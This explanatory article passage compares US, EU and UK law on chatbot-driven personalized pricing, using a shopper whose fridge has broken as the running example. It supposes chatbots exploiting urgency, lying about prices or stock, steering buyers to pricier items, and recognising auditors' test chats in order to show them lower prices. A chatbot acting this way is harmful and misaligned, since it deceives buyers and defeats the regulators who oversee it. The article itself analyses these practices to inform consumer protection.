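None of these laws forbids the extra $60 today. (Future of Privacy Forum gives February 1, 2027 as Connecticut's starting date, but Greenberg Traurig explains that lawmakers revised the rules several times and that the final version starts in July.)

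Connecticut's ban allows discounts and price differences that reflect costs, as long as the store prominently posts the terms. Online businesses that the ban doesn't cover must tell customers when they have used personal data to raise a price, using the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The fridge shopper would learn from this notice that she is paying extra, which she wouldn't learn from New York's sentence.

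The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In Maryland and Connecticut, only the state can act, and a Maryland business that fixes the problem within 45 days of a warning avoids enforcement. New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their losses. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how to calculate a loss. In the fridge case, the loss might be the $60 the other customer saved. But if the store would have charged everyone $830 without personalization, the loss might be only $30.

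### California's failed bill

California's AB 2564 would have banned personalized prices for goods in general, with exceptions for many kinds of discounts. It passed the Assembly 42–21 and the Senate 22–14, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Senate voted on August 31, the last day of the session. The Assembly didn't approve the Senate's changes by the midnight deadline, so the bill never reached the governor, as Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* reported.

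The bill's wording shows how hard it is to write such a law for a chatbot. One version applied only to data collected through "electronic surveillance technology", such as cameras and device tracking, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A store could have argued that a customer who types "my fridge broke" isn't under surveillance. Lawmakers appear to have dropped that condition in the August text on GovBuddy's *AB 2564* (2026), a change that would have brought the remark within the ban.

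The bill also had an exception for negotiation, but only for price differences "based solely on the costs arising from" it, so an extra $60 gained through a chatbot's skillful bargaining would not qualify. The bill exempted car dealers who followed separate rules on quoting a total price, although the best-known evidence of unequal haggling comes from car sales.

### Lies, discrimination and undisclosed bots

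A store's chatbot can generally ask $860 for a fridge and refuse to go lower. But if the shopper asks "Is that what everyone pays?" and the chatbot falsely says yes, the store has probably deceived her. The same goes for a false claim that the fridge is the last one in stock.

A seller can't easily avoid responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

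US discrimination law would help the shopper only if the store treated her differently because of a trait such as her race or sex. Section 1981, a federal law, bans racial discrimination in contracts, including sales. A buyer has to prove that the store would have treated her better if she were of another race, which is very hard with only a single chat as evidence. Federal law has no general ban on charging women more for goods, though some states have their own rules. Charging a buyer more because she is in a hurry isn't discrimination under these laws.

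Maryland's new law adds a stricter rule for the food businesses it covers. They can't use data on a protected characteristic, such as race, to deny a customer an advantage that others get. Unlike the ban on higher food prices, this rule applies to consumer goods in general, so it could cover a fridge sold at a large supermarket.

Laws in California, Utah and Maine also require sellers to be honest about using a bot, but they don't require the store to explain the $60. Since 2019, California has banned businesses from deceiving people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. Utah requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is an AI when a customer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law requires a notice if a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person.

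### The European Union

In an older chapter, the legal scholar Haggai Porat called the United States "the Wild West of algorithmic personalized pricing", less regulated than the EU or China, according to Public Citizen's *Porat chapter on algorithmic personalized pricing*. The new state laws have narrowed the gap. Connecticut now goes further than the EU in banning personalized prices. The EU allows them but has more general rules about how a store sets them.

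Suppose the shopper lives in Ireland. Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers that use automated decision-making to personalize prices to tell consumers so before they buy. The rule doesn't depend on how the store got the information, so it should cover a price based on a remark in a chat. But like New York's law, it doesn't require the store to say how much the price changed or why. If she finds a cheaper fridge the next day, she can usually cancel the online purchase, because she has 14 days to do so without giving a reason, but she may have to pay to return the first fridge.

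The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The chat log would be evidence that the store knew the shopper's fridge had broken. But the practice is aggressive only if the store also harassed, coerced or unduly influenced her, and a high quote alone probably isn't enough. She would have a stronger case if the chatbot had also told her that her food and insulin would spoil unless she ordered within ten minutes.

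The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to anything a shopper types that the store can link to her. The store needs a legal basis for using what she types, must tell her what it uses her data for, and can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A shopper who mentions her broken fridge to get quick delivery could reasonably argue that raising the price is a different purpose. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that affect people as seriously as a legal decision would. European regulators have said that a price high enough to stop someone from buying could qualify, but an extra €60 on a fridge probably doesn't.

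EU discrimination law covers more than the US rules do. It bans some practices that look neutral but put people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. If people from one ethnic group paid more because the chatbot misread their dialect as urgency, they would not have to prove that the store intended it.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Neither is likely to apply when a buyer with a broken fridge loses €60, because anyone's fridge can break and the loss is small. A chatbot that pushed people in debt into ruinous loans would be a more realistic target.

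Since August 2, 2026, developers have also had to design conversational AI systems so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The shopper would learn from this that she isn't confiding in a human, but she would learn nothing about the price.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with problems such as manipulative design and unfair personalization. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so stores don't have to follow it yet.

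### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the rule on disclosing personalized prices took effect, and has no equivalent. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair selling more generally, including misleading omissions and aggressive practices. The relevant part, in force since April 2025, lets the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

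If the shopper lives in Leeds and pays £60 more, the regulator could ask whether the average consumer would have decided differently if the store had told them the reason for the price. Many shoppers would probably have looked elsewhere, but no court has ruled on a case like this.

In March 2026, the regulator published guidance telling businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. The store therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that it had rented the chatbot and didn't know how it set prices.

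### Facts that the buyer volunteers

Lawmakers wrote most pricing rules with browsing histories and tracking in mind, but many definitions are broad enough to cover a chat. In the United States, the main uncertainty is about laws that depend on how the seller collected the data. Connecticut's law covers personal data collected through "any technology", and its examples include cameras and sensors. A chatbot is a technology, so the law probably covers the fridge remark, but a store could argue that lawmakers meant only surveillance.

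The same remark can also have different legal consequences depending on whether the shopper makes it to a chatbot or a human salesperson. If a salesperson heard it and decided to add $60, New York wouldn't require a notice because no algorithm set the price. One defense of this difference is that a chatbot can raise prices this way for thousands of people at once. But a store could avoid the rule by having an employee choose the price after reading the chatbot's summary.

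The law is also weak on consent. Maryland lets covered businesses offer a price to consumers who agree to provide information in exchange. A chatbot might ask, "May I use what you tell me to find your best price?" Many shoppers would say yes without realizing that their answers could raise the price. An honest seller would have to disclose that possibility in the notice.

### Negotiated discounts

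These laws are harder to apply to haggling. Suppose the fridge has a list price of $860, and the previous customer talked the chatbot down to $800. The store can say it never raised the shopper's price and only gave someone else a discount. She still pays $60 more, and the chatbot may have refused her a discount because she was desperate.

Under New York's law, the customer who got the discount might see the notice, because the algorithm used his offers to set his price. The shopper should see it too if the algorithm used her remark to deny her a discount. But the store could claim that she got the list price, and she would have no way to check.

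If New York's law applies to haggling at all, it could require the notice on almost every counteroffer, since a buyer's bids are data about that buyer. A notice that appeared that often wouldn't help anyone tell a fair response to a low bid from a higher price charged because the buyer's fridge is broken.

Connecticut and New Jersey require sellers to make the terms of their discounts public. A store can advertise $60 off for students or new customers, but it can't easily advertise that it withholds the discount from buyers who seem desperate. This should stop a store from setting a high list price and secretly giving discounts to everyone except people in a hurry. It would also make ordinary haggling difficult, because a seller who publishes the lowest price it will accept has nothing left to negotiate.

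### Steering without changing the price

Now suppose the store charges everyone $800 for one fridge and $860 for another. After hearing that the shopper is in a hurry, the chatbot shows her only the $860 one. She spends the same extra $60, but the personalized-pricing laws above don't apply because every customer would pay the same price for the same fridge.

The general rules on deception still apply. The chatbot can't claim that the cheaper fridge is out of stock if it isn't, and a store that hides a sponsor's payment may be breaking the law in all three jurisdictions. EU and UK law specifically require businesses to disclose paid placement in search results. But if the store just earns a higher margin on the $860 fridge, there is no sponsor's payment to disclose. Most consumer law lets a shop promote whatever it likes, and a chatbot has no general duty to mention the cheapest suitable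 product. A duty of loyalty to the buyer would change that, but shops rarely owe one.

A strict ban on personalized prices could encourage steering. A store that can't charge the shopper $60 more for the same fridge can still profit from her urgency by choosing what to show her.

### An experiment on bargaining with an algorithm

In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) tested how buyers respond when the law gives them a notice or control over their data. The 1,207 American participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds. The price started at $7 for everyone, then rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Participants learned that a round was the last only when it began. One in ten received a payout based on a randomly chosen round.

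Some participants also got a notice that their decisions could affect later prices. Others got the notice and, from the second round, could stop the algorithm from using their latest decision. One group made this choice before deciding whether to buy, like someone refusing cookies on a website. Another made it afterward, like someone asking a company to delete data. If they blocked the data, the price stayed the same.

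The table takes the example of a buyer who values the gift card at $8 and faces a price of $7. It shows why refusing a good offer can leave the buyer better off, and how control over data changes this.

| Choice at $7 | Gain now | Next price | Gain if they buy next time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $1 | $8 | $0 | $1 |
| Refuse | $0 | $6 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy and block the data | $1 | $7 | $1 | $2 |

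People learned to refuse. In the second round, 45% of those who knew it was the last round bought the card, compared with about 29% of those who expected to continue and 25% of those who expected to continue and had seen the notice. Among people who had seen the notice, 55% turned down a second-round price no higher than what they later said the card was worth to them, compared with 24% of people who had no notice and knew they were in their last round.

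Participants also used their data rights strategically, but far from perfectly. They let the algorithm use their decision about 80% of the time, but the same person was about 14 percentage points less likely to allow this after choosing to buy than after choosing not to. The effect was clearer among people who could delete the data afterward, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

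The experiment therefore suggests that a notice can help buyers push prices down but also makes them pass up worthwhile purchases. Control over their data can protect buyers from a price rise without making them miss those purchases. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms* (Porat, 2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that mandatory disclosure can reduce overall welfare, while rights to delete data or opt out of its collection could increase it.

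These results apply better to someone who buys groceries every week than to someone who needs a fridge today. Even with the notice, participants didn't behave strategically in the first round, because they first had to see the price change. The fridge shopper buys only once and can't easily hold out for a better price next week. Porat also studied what participants bought rather than what they said, made the notice unusually short, and forced participants to look at it. The experiment had no rival shops, so it couldn't test whether a notice leads shoppers to buy elsewhere, which would be its most useful effect for them.

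The right to delete data would help her if she could tell the store to delete the remark and quote again. But companies have a month to answer such a request under the GDPR and 45 days in California, and she would have bought a fridge by then.

### Disclosure, data limits, bans or audits?

Disclosure interferes least with honest sellers, and it would help the fridge shopper if another store could deliver today. But it helps least when buyers have nowhere else to buy. If the shopper lives in a small town with one appliance store, she would learn from a perfect notice that she is paying an extra $60, but she would still have to pay it. A notice that reads "We added $60 because you need this today" is also more useful than a sentence about algorithms.

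A limit on data use could let the store use the remark to arrange delivery but not to set the price. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues for going beyond disclosure to limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers more control. But one conversation serves both purposes, and if the same model advises the shopper and negotiates with her, it is hard to prove that the remark did not affect the price.

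A store could solve this by having separate software set the price without access to the chat. If the buyer haggles, that software could receive only the buyer's offers, much as the statistical routine in Alibaba's FishBargain does. Someone in a hurry may still make higher offers, so the offers would reveal some information. Lawmakers may also find broad limits on data excessive. In 2026, California's governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data such as people's location, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

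A ban on personalized prices would protect shoppers even if they had no other store to go to. The main drawback is that they would lose discounts. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* gives the example of a coupon for a product that a customer hasn't bought for months. If the coupon persuades the customer to buy, both the customer and the seller can gain. The ZipRecruiter simulations suggest that a ban could raise prices for most customers even if it left customers as a group better off.

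KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters replied that shops could still give discounts if they explained who qualified. That would allow student discounts and loyalty programs. It wouldn't allow a private discount for someone who tells a chatbot that money is tight, because everyone would say so once the rule was public. A narrower ban on raising the price because of an emergency would keep most discounts and still cover the fridge example. But the store could call the higher price its list price, so regulators would have to check who was getting discounts.

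Audits can find overcharging that individual buyers can't see, because a regulator can easily run far more test chats than a shopper can. An auditor could run the scripted-chat test described earlier, with half of the testers mentioning a broken fridge. If quotes also varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of $100, the auditor would need about 44 chats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a $60 difference in the average quote.

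California adopted a framework for independent AI audits in 2026, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the usefulness of an audit depends on the rule it checks. If charging more for urgency is legal, an auditor can confirm that the store does it, and the shopper still won't get her $60 back. Unless the auditor can inspect the real chat logs and the prices that followed, a store could also recognize the auditor's repeated messages and respond with the lower price.
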